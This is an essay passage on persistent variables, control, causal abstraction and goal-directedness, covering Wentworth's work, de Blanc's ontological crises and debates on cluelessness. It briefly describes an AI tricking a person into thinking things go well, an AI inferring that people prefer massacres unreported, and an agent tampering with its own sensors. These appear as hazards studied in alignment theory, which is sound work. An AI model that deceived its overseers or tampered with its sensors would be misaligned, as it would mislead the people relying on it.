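The first term is the size of the summary, as before. I_c is the average number of bits by which setting Z reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y. It is zero for the harmless mutation. To calculate I_c, researchers need either an experiment or enough background data to separate causes from correlations. Here they could compare mice with and without the mutation within each strain.

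A coarse variable can usually be set in more than one way. Simoes and colleagues average over these ways, in practice giving each setting of X equal weight beforehand. Hoel made a similar choice, and Eberhardt and Lee's objection about total cholesterol applies here too.

Causal abstraction is stricter. It requires every fine intervention that realises a coarse one to have the same coarse result. If M is the detailed model, E the coarse model and τ the map from detailed states to coarse ones, then

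τ(M(do(μ))) = E(do(ν))

for every coarse intervention ν and every detailed intervention μ that realises it. (If the models involve chance, the probabilities have to match.) We can set K to 1 with N at either value, and K is 1 at the next step in both cases, so K passes. The variable that is 1 only when both bits are 1 fails, just as it failed closure, because the different ways of setting it to 0 lead to different forecasts.

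N also passes, so causal abstraction does not select for lasting variables any more than closure does. It also does not require that anyone be able to carry out the interventions. A model of the tides, for example, can include the effect of moving the moon. Rosas and colleagues discuss feasibility in *Software in the natural world*. Setting the momentum of one particular molecule in a glass of water is almost impossible, whereas warming the whole glass is easy. They suggest that a system has something like software to the extent that it can be controlled at a given scale with a reasonable amount of energy.

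### Telling valid abstractions from invalid ones

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing metrics can detect a false claim of causal abstraction. They assembled ten systems with well-established coarse descriptions, including a gas of interacting particles, a predator-prey population, and an early microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor. They also made broken versions and scored the valid and invalid pairs with more than thirty metrics.

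Only metrics based on interventions reliably distinguished the two. A close match to observed behaviour was not enough to distinguish them, and scores based on the ordinary and causal information bottlenecks did poorly, often assigning large errors to valid descriptions.

Six smaller experiments show why observation fails to distinguish a true description of a system from a false one. In one, the true system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the false description has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so they agree on z for every x. But if an experimenter sets m to 6, the true system gives z = 9 and the false description predicts z = 7.

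Another experiment has a hidden path. In the description, x determines m and m determines y, and two other variables, a and b, are omitted as irrelevant. In the broken version, y is also 1 whenever exactly one of a and b is 1. Both are normally 0, so the path has no effect until someone changes one of them. Méloux and colleagues propose a metric that averages the disagreement between the two models over many random interventions, including some on the omitted variables. Only the versions of the metric that included those interventions passed all six experiments.

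This matters for dissipation because anyone who discards a detail is claiming that it makes no difference to what remains. The evidence for testing omitted variables is limited, though, and comes mostly from small examples designed to have hidden paths, since only two of the ten main systems omit any variables. Random testing can also miss rare failures. If a description is wrong for one intervention in a million, an experimenter needs about three million random trials for a 95 percent chance of finding the error. For example, someone disturbing atomic nuclei at random would almost never produce the pulse that causes a spin echo.

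### Control by feedback

In 2000 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much information can improve control. Let ΔH be the amount by which a controller reduces the entropy of a system. Then

ΔH with feedback ≤ greatest ΔH without feedback + I(X;C),

where I(X;C) is the information that the controller's measurements give it about the system's state. Each bit of measurement can remove at most one further bit of uncertainty.

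Suppose N is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent can only flip it, not set it. Without observing N, the agent can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown bit gives another unknown bit. A sensor that is right nine times in ten provides 0.531 bits of information about N. If the agent flips N whenever the sensor reads 0, N ends up as 1 with probability 0.9. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, the largest reduction the limit allows.

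Feedback can also overcome the fading of N. Suppose the agent knows the starting value of N and can choose whether to reverse it before each of ten steps. The agent has 0.008 bits of control over the final value if it has to make all ten choices in advance, but 0.531 bits if it can read N accurately before the last step.

Chaos can help an agent control a system if the agent has feedback, because small pushes grow into large effects. Take a number x between 0 and 1. At each step, double it and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any change to x doubles at each step and grows about a millionfold in twenty steps, so a push of less than a millionth can send x anywhere in its range in that time.

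Whether this counts as control depends on how well the agent knows x. An agent that knows x to within 10⁻⁸ can predict the result of each push to within about 0.01, and its choice of push transmits 6.6 bits to the outcome. An agent that knows x only to within a thousandth can make the same pushes and change the outcome just as much, but its forecast is the same whichever push it chooses. The consequence is therefore dissipated for that agent, and it has practically no control.

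Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 how to use small pushes to keep a chaotic system in regular motion. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, all unstable. The controller waits until the system comes close to the chosen path, then measures the deviation at each step and corrects it before it can grow. William Ditto and colleagues soon used this method on a metal ribbon swaying chaotically in a magnetic field.

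In the doubling example, x can alternate between ⅓ and ⅔ forever, but a deviation of 0.002 from this path would grow to about half the range in eight steps. The agent can prevent this by measuring x to within 0.001 at each step and subtracting twice the measured deviation after the next doubling. This keeps x within 0.002 of the path indefinitely, with no correction larger than 0.006.

Each doubling adds one bit of uncertainty, so by Touchette and Lloyd's limit the agent has to gain at least one bit from measurement at every step. This is easy for a single number but infeasible for every molecule in a gas. Four litres of air would require about 7 × 10³² bits of measurement a second, even at one bit per molecule per collision. In smaller systems, though, an agent can make a variable predictable by controlling it, even if the variable would be unpredictable when left alone. For example, a bicycle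 stays upright for an hour only because someone is riding it.

### The encrypted file

An effect can last forever and still be noise to almost everyone, as with an encrypted file. Suppose an agent chooses a bit K, combines it with a secret random bit R, and writes 1 to a file if they differ and 0 if they match. The file never changes, but the agent's choice of K transmits 0 bits to someone who reads only the file and 1 bit to someone who also has R.

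In practice, a 256-bit key can protect a file of any size. Erasing the only copy of the key makes an encrypted drive unreadable without changing any bit on the drive, so measuring the drive's weight, temperature or proportion of 1s would not reveal the loss. Criminals who encrypt a hospital's records and demand payment for the key have power over the hospital because they hold 256 bits that look as random as the final positions of molecules in a gas. A coarse-graining that discarded everything random-looking would also discard the key.

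Someone without R can still flip the file's one bit, which always reverses the value of K that a reader with the key will recover. But they can't tell whether they have changed that value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If they had R, they could set it to whichever they liked.

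## Why goals might be defined over variables that persist

Measures of control such as empowerment leave out what the agent wants. Researchers usually describe this with a utility function, u, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Before writing such a function, they have to decide what an outcome is. It could be the value of K at step ten, or a complete record of every particle from the beginning of the universe to its end.

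### The triviality problem

If outcomes can be complete histories, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a simple construction in 2018. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Any system can be described as maximising a function that gives the highest possible score at every step to whatever the system does. Grace (2021), in a reply to Shah, illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. In an interview with AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner said that the human race trivially maximises a function that equals 1 if the history of the universe is exactly what it was. He doubted that people are well described as maximising an objective in any more meaningful sense.

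A rock can be said to "want" to do whatever it does. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a rock might have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees might have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. The paper also mentions an even simpler function that fits every behaviour, which assigns zero to everything, so that no action is better than another.

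If we know only that a machine maximises some function of complete histories, we can't predict anything about what it will do. Shah was criticising the argument that an intelligent machine must pursue goals in the ordinary sense because it must maximise expected utility. He thought this conclusion needed a further reason, such as the fact that people train machines to bring about particular outcomes.

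Abel and colleagues conclude that we need an extra principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. If persistence could serve as this principle, the choice would be less arbitrary, because which variables persist depends largely on how the world works.

### Steering things that are far away

In 2022 Wentworth proposed counting something as an agent only if it optimises things many causal steps away from itself. For example, someone who sends out invitations this week is steering a party next month. A rock steers only its own motion, so the rest of a room stays much the same whether or not the rock is in it.

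Wentworth wanted this idea, which he calls optimisation at a distance, to solve two other problems. Researchers usually draw a boundary around an agent and call whatever crosses it outwards an action and inwards an observation. But air molecules constantly bounce off a person's skin and hair, and nobody would call these collisions actions. It is also unclear where the boundary should be, since a driver may treat the car almost as part of their body.

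The Telephone Theorem implies that only a summary of what happens near the agent reaches anything far away. Wentworth therefore redefines the agent's actions as the part of this summary that flows outwards, and its observations as the part that flows inwards. This leaves out the molecular collisions, except for their effect on quantities such as temperature and pressure. Because the summary is nearly the same at every layer, we can also move the agent's boundary from the driver's skin to the outside of the car and still describe the same agent. Wentworth compares an agent to a phased array, a set of small antennas whose coordinated waves add up to one strong beam.

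In his AXRP interview, Wentworth added that most things in a large world are far from any given agent, so most utility functions must mainly concern distant things. This is true of functions picked at random, but people don't pick their goals at random.

Some readers had doubts about the proposal. One thought it assumed that the agent already has the right concepts, because the summary now defines the agent's observations. The same reader said that telling a person from a rock is easy, and that the hard case is an agent whose aims we can't recognise because it is too clumsy or unfamiliar.

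### Turning distant goals into nearby ones

Wentworth raised a more technical objection himself. Let X be something distant and A the agent's action, and define a new utility function over actions:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here E means the expected value. An agent that maximises u also maximises u′, so any distant goal is equivalent to a nearby one. A host who wants guests to enjoy a party, for example, behaves exactly like someone who values sending invitations by however much enjoyment they can be expected to produce. (Dynamic programming, a standard method of planning, works backwards from a goal in this way.)

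Wentworth replied that the conversion may not work in the other direction. Suppose that X is the value of K at step ten. Then u′ has to be the same for both settings of N, because N has no effect on K. An agent that wants to set the two bits to match has a nearby goal, but no goal about K at step ten would lead to the same preferences. Wentworth admitted that he had not yet shown that the condition was non-trivial, meaning that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't.

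In the two-bit world, if X includes N as well as K, every nearby goal is equivalent to a distant one. Setting N to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that N is 1 ten steps later by 0.107. So an agent that assigns utility 1 to the act of setting N to 1 behaves just like an agent that assigns utility 9.3 to N being 1 at step ten, or about 70,000 to N being 1 at step fifty. Requiring goals to be about the distant future therefore rules out goals only if we also limit how large the utilities can be or which distant variables they can depend on.

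In a reversible world that includes the agent, even limiting the size of the utilities doesn't stop a utility function from rewarding arbitrary behavior. The exact position and velocity of every particle a century from now will still encode whether someone clapped in an empty hall today. A utility function over that future microstate can therefore reward the clap, or anything else the person did, with a single unit of utility.

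### Behaviour that no distant goal explains

In *a simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth later proved that the condition is non-trivial in a simplified case. In this case, the agent can see the complete state of its world, the result of each action is certain, and utility depends only on the state at a final time T. Some policies can then be optimal only if every final state has the same utility.

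His example is a policy of always staying in the same state when the agent could move to any other. If this policy is optimal, each state must be at least as good as every other, so they are all equally good. Suppose an agent could set K at every step but always leaves it alone. K then ends at 0 if it started at 0 and at 1 if it started at 1, although the agent could have set it to either value. No preference about the final value of K explains this, whereas an agent that always sets K to 1 could well prefer 1.

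A second example, from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, concerns someone who could always keep the snack they have, but swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If only the final snack matters, then

value(cookie) ≥ value(pizza) ≥ value(carrot) ≥ value(cookie),

so all three have the same value. But if the moments along the way can matter too, this person may just enjoy swapping. Wentworth points out that once we can attach any reward we like to each step, every policy becomes optimal for some set of rewards.

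He compares this to electric fields. Any field can arise from some arrangement of charges, so no field is surprising by itself. In empty space, though, only certain fields are possible. Similarly, goals restrict behaviour only at a distance from the things they are directly about. The rock counts as an optimiser only of things very close to itself.

The theorem allows for small mistakes, since a nearly optimal agent must place nearly equal value on the states it chooses between inconsistently. Uncertainty is a bigger problem, because the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state. This is partly because the agent may use the world to store information for itself. One reader also objected that an agent can do more than either pursue a distant goal or behave like a rock. For example, someone may want to get out of debt eventually and also want to act with integrity every day.

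The proof also depends on how we describe the states, because inconsistent choices can arise only when different pasts lead to the same state. In the snack example, a cookie that someone got by trading a pizza has to count as the same outcome as a cookie they had from the start. If every state included a full record of the past, no two histories would lead to the same state, and the theorem would not rule out any policy. Wentworth's theorem therefore shows that having goals over distant, coarse variables rules out some policies, but someone has to choose those variables before applying it.

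*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) lets the researcher choose which variables a system might be trying to influence. Its measure is the number of bits by which a goal improves predictions of the system's choices, compared with assuming that the system chooses at random. The predictions assume whatever level of skill fits the system's behaviour best. Suppose a mouse must choose between two places and can smell which one has cheese. The goal of getting cheese scores 0.28 bits if the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and 1 bit if it always does.

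They prove that the score is zero if the system has no influence on the target, so nobody can have the tide, T, as a goal in this sense. However, the score is not higher just because a variable lasts longer. An agent that always sets N to 1 scores 1 bit for the goal of having N equal 1 at step fifty, although its choice changes the probability by only one part in 70,000, because multiplying a utility function by a constant never changes the score. The score measures how well a goal predicts an agent's choice, and an agent can predictably pursue something it hardly affects.

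### The reduction argument

Another argument for persistent variables places no restriction on what the agent wants. It begins with an agent whose utility may depend on every microscopic detail, and shows that the agent might as well ignore most of them when it acts. Let K be the persistent variables at the time the agent cares about, and D all the remaining details of the world at that time. The argument has three premises:

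- The agent ranks its actions by expected utility, E[u(K, D) | do(a)], using probabilities that reflect what it knows.
- Utility depends only on the state of the world at that time, not on the action itself or on anything that happens in between.
- The action affects the details only through K. In symbols, P(d | k, do(a)) = P(d | k) for every available action a.

We can write the probability of any outcome as the probability of k multiplied by the probability of d given k. Since the action affects only the first of these, we have

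E[u(K, D) | do(a)] = Σₖ P(k | do(a)) Σ_d P(d | k) u(k, d) = Σₖ P(k | do(a)) ū(k)

where ū(k) is the average utility of all the details that could accompany k. The right-hand side is the expected value of a utility function over K alone. For any utility function over microstates, there is therefore a utility function over K that ranks the agent's actions in exactly the same order.

For example, suppose a player chooses how many dice to roll and wins if they add up to exactly seven. Here K is the number of dice and D is what they show. The chance of winning, ū, is zero with one die, 16.7 percent with two, 6.9 percent with three and 1.5 percent with four. The player cares only about what the dice show, but someone who knew only these four chances could choose equally well.

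The premises are stricter than they look. If the agent also cares about the first step after its action, D must include N at that step, and the agent's choice changes the probability that N is 1 from 0.1 to 0.9. Each "action" must also be a complete plan, including the agent's responses to what it observes later. An agent that can read and reset N just before step ten still controls N at that time, so the third premise fails. It would also fail in the spin-echo experiment for someone with a radio transmitter.

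### What the goal is about

If the premises hold, the agent loses nothing by using ū to make decisions. It needs to store only one number for each value of K, and it can estimate these numbers from examples without listing every possible arrangement of the details.

This doesn't show that the agent's goal is about K. A second player might not care what the dice show but like rolling two dice best, then three, then four, and dislike rolling one. This player would make the same choices as the player who wants a total of seven. But if someone offered to let them turn over one die after the roll, only the player who wants seven would have a reason to accept. The utility function ū combines what the agent wants with facts about the available actions and how the world responds to them, so it can change when those facts change, even if what the agent wants stays the same.

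*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the related difficulty of distinguishing a system that pursues one goal from a system that pursues a more finely specified version of it. Researchers face this difficulty whether they observe a system's behaviour or look for goals inside it. The reduction argument explains why observing behaviour may not be enough. As long as nothing the agent can do affects the details separately from K, its choices give no evidence of whether it cares about those details. To find out, an experimenter would have to give it a new option, such as turning over a die.

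The reduced goal can even be empty. Suppose that an agent wants K and N to match at some very distant time. N will then be almost equally likely to have either value, so ū is one half whether K is 0 or 1. The agent has a definite wish, but it has no reason to prefer any of its actions. (People also value some things that leave no lasting trace, which is a separate difficulty.)

Wentworth's view that people's values are about variables in their own models gives a different reason to think their goals are high-level. As he said on the AXRP podcast, the world was made of quantum fields long before anyone's model included them, so ordinary human goals can't be about the fields directly.

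This claim about what goals refer to seems plausible for people, although the reduction argument can't establish it. But it supports defining goals over the variables in people's models, and those variables needn't persist. A person's model can include a ripple on a pond or the expression on someone's face as easily as a building.

### When the details are slightly controllable

In practice, actions nearly always have some small effect on the details that doesn't go through K. We can work out how much this matters. Let Q(d | k) be a fixed distribution over the details for each value of K, and use it to calculate ū. Suppose that, given K, no available action changes the probability of any event involving the details by more than ε from its value under Q. Let R be the largest difference that the details can make to utility while K stays the same. Then for every action a,

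|E[u(K, D) | do(a)] − Σₖ P(k | do(a)) ū(k)| ≤ εR.

An action can move at most a fraction ε of the probability from the worst details to the best ones, which changes the average by at most εR. If the ū scores of two actions differ by more than 2εR, the action with the higher score must be better. An agent that always picks the highest score loses at most 2εR in expected utility, because it can overrate its choice by up to εR and underrate the best alternative by up to the same amount.

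In the two-bit world, suppose an agent gets a utility of v_K if K is 1 at step ten, plus v_N if N is 1. Treating N as a fair coin gives an ε of 0.054, since the agent can raise the probability that N is 1 to 0.554 or lower it to 0.446, and R is v_N. An agent that ignores N and happens to set it to 0 loses 0.107 v_N compared with setting it to 1. This loss is exactly 2εR, so no general bound of this kind can be tighter.

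Measuring the effect in bits makes it look much smaller. After ten steps, N contains only 0.008 bits about the agent's choice, less than a hundredth of what K contains, but the choice still changes the probability that N is 1 by more than a tenth. For small effects like this one, the information is proportional to the square of the change in probability. A general result called Pinsker's inequality gives

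ε ≤ √(0.35 b),

where b is the relative entropy in bits, a standard measure of how easily someone could tell the actual distribution of the details from Q. Even if b is only a millionth of a bit, the action may change a probability by as much as 0.0006. This could matter a great deal if the event in question is a death or a war.

### Weighing persistence against stakes

So far the agent could set both bits, and had no reason to neglect N. Now suppose that it has time to set only one and must leave the other to a fair coin toss. Setting K to 1 raises the probability that K is 1 at step ten from 0.5 to 1, which is worth 0.5 v_K. Setting N to 1 raises the corresponding probability for N from 0.5 to 0.554, which is worth 0.054 v_N. The agent should therefore set N first if it values N more than about nine times as much as K. This threshold depends on how long the agent has to wait:

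| Steps until the outcome counts | Change in probability from setting N to 1 instead of 0 | How many times as much as K the agent must value N to set it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 87 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 70,000 |

People often make this kind of judgement. Most would rather have a seat belt than their favourite seat, even though fastening the belt for a short drive changes their chance of surviving it by much less than one in a million, while choosing a seat determines where they sit with near certainty.

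Weighing variables by bits instead of probabilities would lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent multiplied the value of each bit by the information its action transmits to that bit ten steps later. It would set K first unless it valued N at least 120 times as much as K. If it valued N 50 times as much, it would choose K for an expected gain of 0.5 v_K, even though setting N would give an expected gain of 2.7 v_K.

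## Things that matter but leave no lasting trace

A dentist has a reason to offer a patient an anesthetic injection before drilling, because it prevents pain. That is true even if, a month later, the patient has forgotten the visit and no forecast about the tooth or anything else depends on whether the patient had the injection. Limiting goals to variables that persist would wrongly exclude this reason.

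### A pain, a diary and a record

In the dentist's case, the problem comes from looking too far ahead. The drilling starts only minutes after the injection, and over those minutes the effect is dependable. In the two-bit world, suppose an agent gains one unit of utility for every step at which N is 1. Setting N to 1 instead of 0 adds 0.8 units on average at the first step, 0.64 at the second, and so on, for a total that never exceeds 4 however long the world lasts. About 3.6 of those units come in the first ten steps, and the agent keeps them after the influence fades.

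Inventing a variable for the total pain that anyone has felt so far is a poor way to make pain count as lasting. Every pain would permanently raise this total, but nothing in the world need store it. Wentworth's theorem about distant goals also showed the danger of putting a record of the past into every state, which is that any goal would then count as a goal about something lasting.

Someone who burns a diary wants its contents to dissipate. Persistence handles this apparent counterexample fairly well, because burnt paper stays burnt, so whether a readable copy exists is itself a lasting variable. The right distance here is long enough to cover any time when someone might look. If the secret is a single bit stored in N, a writer who wants readers to guess it correctly no more than 51 percent of the time has to keep them away for eighteen steps.

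The harder part is that the writer's goal concerns what other people can work out from the ash, which depends on their instruments as well as on how the ash is arranged. Anyone in Herculaneum would have given up on the scrolls that Vesuvius carbonised in AD 79, but researchers have begun to read them with X-ray scans and machine learning.

Accuracy is a worse problem. Suppose the last witness to a battle tells a historian who won, and then dies. The historian writes down either the truth or the opposite, and every other trace of the battle disappears. To model this, let the agent read N at the start and write either the same value or the opposite one into K, where it stays forever. The choice changes the probability that the record is accurate from 0 to 1, the largest predictable consequence possible. But someone who examines N and K at step fifty has the same chance of finding that they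 match in either case, to within one part in 70,000.

Evaluating the goal earlier, on the day of writing, helps the historian, who can still check the record against the witness, but not an archivist at step fifty who is deciding whether to correct the book. Reversing K would certainly change whether the record is accurate, but no state of the world at step fifty or later shows whether the reversal would make it accurate or inaccurate. The problem in this case is persistence itself, because accuracy relates a present record to a past event, and a goal defined over the state at any single later time can't express that relation.

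### Who chooses the distance

The best defense of persistence is to require an action's influence to last only until the time the agent cares about, which need not be in the far future. This handles the dentist and diary examples. It also fits the reduction argument, which only concerned variables that carry an action's influence to that time.

This reply weakens the idea's original appeal, which was that the variables could be derived from physics without anyone having to say what they wanted. Now the agent has to specify a length of time, and physics determines which variables carry influence for that long. An anaesthetist and a town planner care about different timescales, so they will get different lists of variables from the same physical laws.

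The agent also has to specify a place. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that each direction can give a different abstraction of the house. His redundancy version doesn't require choosing a direction, but someone still has to specify the region they care about.

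Once the time and place are settled, physics limits which variables can carry a message there, and nobody can decide that the velocities of air molecules will do it. But people who care about pain care about it at every moment, including the first moments after they act. An action's influence is still spread over many details then, so the list of variables that matter to these people may be very long.

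### The Pointers Problem

Even when the time and place are clear, "pain" has to be a variable in somebody's model of the world. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the resulting difficulty and argues that human values are functions of latent variables in human models.

By elimination, people's values must be functions of things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness. They can't be functions of what people see and hear, because someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and may never find out. For the same reason, they can't be functions of people's own estimates. Wentworth, for example, doesn't want an AI to trick him into thinking that things are going well. Nor can they be functions of the complete microscopic state, for the reason Wentworth gave about quantum fields. People want the things they infer to be a certain way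 in reality, but those things are defined inside a model that may be wrong. It is therefore unclear how a helper who knows there are no ghosts should help someone who sincerely wants ghosts to be happy.

An AI that adopts the person's model of the world will make that person's mistakes, but if it uses its own, better model, it may find nothing there that corresponds to what the person values. Asking people doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. They rank worlds where the news shows mass graves low, and the AI concludes that they prefer massacres to go unreported. If it describes its planned actions instead, people may lack the concepts to judge them, as a premodern thinker would if asked about genetic engineering.

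In later commentary on the essay, Wentworth says he values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai but never needs to think about that person, because noise drowns out any effect he has on them. If his utility is a sum over many people, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only X₃, he can compare the options using f(X₃) alone. So a goal can cover far more than the agent can predictably influence. The agent can use the persistence of its effects to decide which terms to work out before acting, but that gives it no reason to delete the others from the goal.

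A variable can also persist without anyone being able to check it. Wentworth imagines paying to have his name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that leaves the solar system. If someone removed the plaque just before launch, he would have lost something he cared about and might never know.

### When the model of the world changes

An agent can face the same problem alone when it replaces its own model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms. Defining the goal over sensor readings would avoid this problem, because those don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this option because the agent's builders care about the world, and an agent that cares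 only about its sensors may tamper with them.

His solution translates the old goal. Let U be a utility function over the states of the old model, O₀. We look for a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model, O₁, a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ in the other direction and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. If T₀ and T₁ are the models' transition probabilities for some action, the requirements are

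ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀.

The first condition means that if we translate a new state into the old model, run that model for one step, and translate the result back, we get nearly what the new model predicts. A similar condition applies to the agent's sensor readings. A computer search looks for the φ and ψ that minimize the total error, measured by relative entropy.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map found in ten searches matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the middle cell almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.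 If it had wanted to stand in the old second cell, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second cell and 0.503 to the middle one, and it is less obvious that this matches the original goal.

Suppose an agent's old model contains K and a hidden bit G, which never changes and which nothing can detect, while its new model contains only K. De Blanc's criterion then gives every new state an even chance of corresponding to G = 0 or G = 1. An agent that wanted G to be 1 now assigns every outcome a value of one half, so it has no reason to prefer any action. That seems reasonable for a goal about something undetectable, such as a ghost. But someone who cared about ghosts might prefer to transfer that concern to living relatives, and no formula can settle whether they should.

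De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too long for large ones. It also compares predictions over only one step, so it has no tendency to preserve lasting variables in particular.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposes that the agent permanently keep one vague model, which might include people and whether each is well or ill, but not how they change. Every detailed hypothesis must then include a map from its own states to those of the vague model, where utility is defined. The agent can learn about viruses without changing what it counts as good, but it can't consider a hypothesis that has no such map. Lasting, widely shared variables would suit the vague model, because most hypotheses are likely to include them.

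Natural latents would help with both problems for some concepts. Examining one tree tells an observer about others, so a mind with a very different model could notice the pattern and find what people mean by "tree". A pain shows in the face, voice and nerves at once, so another mind could identify it even if it lasts only seconds. A smile that hides misery is a harder case, since the outward signs don't reveal what people care about. The theory gives no guarantee for the outcome of the forgotten battle, because no part of the later world reveals who won.

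The theory also has a gap when an agent changes its model. The main theorem about natural latents assumes that both models make the same predictions, but agents usually change models because the old one predicted badly. Wentworth and Lorell's million-bit channel example shows that even nearly identical predictions may not be enough.

### Whether unforeseeable consequences count

So far we have assumed that an agent can ignore consequences it can't foresee. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, aren't entitled to this assumption. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's story of Richard, a bandit who raids a village in southern Germany around 100 BC and spares a pregnant woman called Angie. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so the Holocaust is one of the consequences of Richard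 sparing her.

Most acts have effects of this kind, because delaying a couple by a few seconds can change which child they conceive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* gives the rest of the argument. An act's foreseeable results are a tiny part of its actual results. If the right act is the one with the best actual results, we can hardly ever tell whether an act was right, even in the case of Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. But we know that decision was wrong, so consequentialism must be false.

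*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) argues that the effects of an act don't die away like ripples on a pond, because an act can change which child is conceived, and a different child leads a different life and affects who is born later. It also argues that the good and bad effects don't reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total is on average about 80 away from zero, and with a million effects it is about 800 away. The direct benefit of helping an old lady across the road is much smaller than that. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 percent confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

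The unforeseeable effects do cancel in expectation, though. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The benefit to the old lady therefore determines which choice has the higher expected value.

Lenman objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour one. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If we know nothing about a book's colour, "red" seems to get a probability of one half when the only alternative is "not red", but a much lower one when it is listed among many colours. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle fails, and that doctors rely on something like a principle of indifference whenever they interpret a medical trial. *Consequentialism and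 cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that consequentialists don't need the principle at all, because nobody has offered a reason on the other side.

Chaos gives this reply a firmer basis than either argument. Take the number that doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part, and suppose an agent's uncertainty about it is spread evenly over an interval 0.001 wide. After thirty doublings the interval has stretched to cover the whole range about a million times. The chance that the number is in the upper half is then one half, to within one part in four million, whichever small push the agent gave it. Someone who spread their uncertainty evenly over the square of the number would get practically the same answer. The choice between descriptions, which causes the trouble with the book, hardly matters here. (Henri Poincaré used this kind of reasoning to explain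 why roulette wheels are fair.)

Shiller reaches a similar conclusion from real chance in the laws of nature rather than from anyone's ignorance. He imagines two coins, one landing heads 98 percent of the time and the other tails 98 percent of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the other coin replaces it. After a hundred tosses, the choice of starting coin changes the chance of heads only from 49.2 to 50.8 percent. History contains vastly more chance events. A pack of cards alone has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders, while Shiller estimates that the future has only about 10³¹ distinguishable levels of value. If each order led to a different future, there would be about 10³⁶ futures for every level. If two acts each leave open an effectively random sample of futures that large, their outcomes will have almost the same distribution.

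The argument's weak point is the description "effectively random". Shiller defends it for routine acts but allows that some special acts set off lasting trends. The expected effect also depends on the value attached to N. The agent's influence on N shrinks by a fifth at every step, but if that value grew by 25 percent at every step, the expected effect would stay constant.

### When the reasons conflict

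Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness and contrasts it with complex cluelessness, in which

- we have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one act would tend to be substantially better,
- we have other reasons to think that those of the alternative would, and
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's lives it saves. But saving children also affects the size of the population, both directly and by changing how many children families decide to have, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding for health care may also reduce the pressure on governments to provide it. Unlike the story about the dictator, these arguments have no exact mirror image.

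Chaos can't help here because these effects don't fade into noise. Suppose a donation certainly does 5 units of good and also sets K to 1. The donor doesn't know whether K = 1 is better than K = 0 by 100 units or worse by 100. If p is the probability that it is better, the donation has an expected value of

5 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 95.

This is 5 when p is 0.5, but negative whenever p is below 0.475. Waiting makes no difference, since K never changes. The donor can predict the effect on K perfectly and still not know what to do. Persistence can even make matters worse, because a lasting effect has more time to do good or harm.

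Greaves explores the idea that a donor in this position should keep a range of probabilities. If p could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the value of the donation ranges from −15 to 25. A liberal rule permits either giving or refusing, a strict rule permits neither, and a third rule leaves it indeterminate whether each choice is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but she admits that choosing a degree course or giving up caffeine has the same structure, and that few people find those decisions deeply troubling.

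Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues that the donor doesn't need a range and can give a single best guess, adding that it might easily change. If p is one half, this donor gives the money and accepts that another month of reading could reverse the decision. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that Greaves's distinction fails and that even the simple cases remain a problem.

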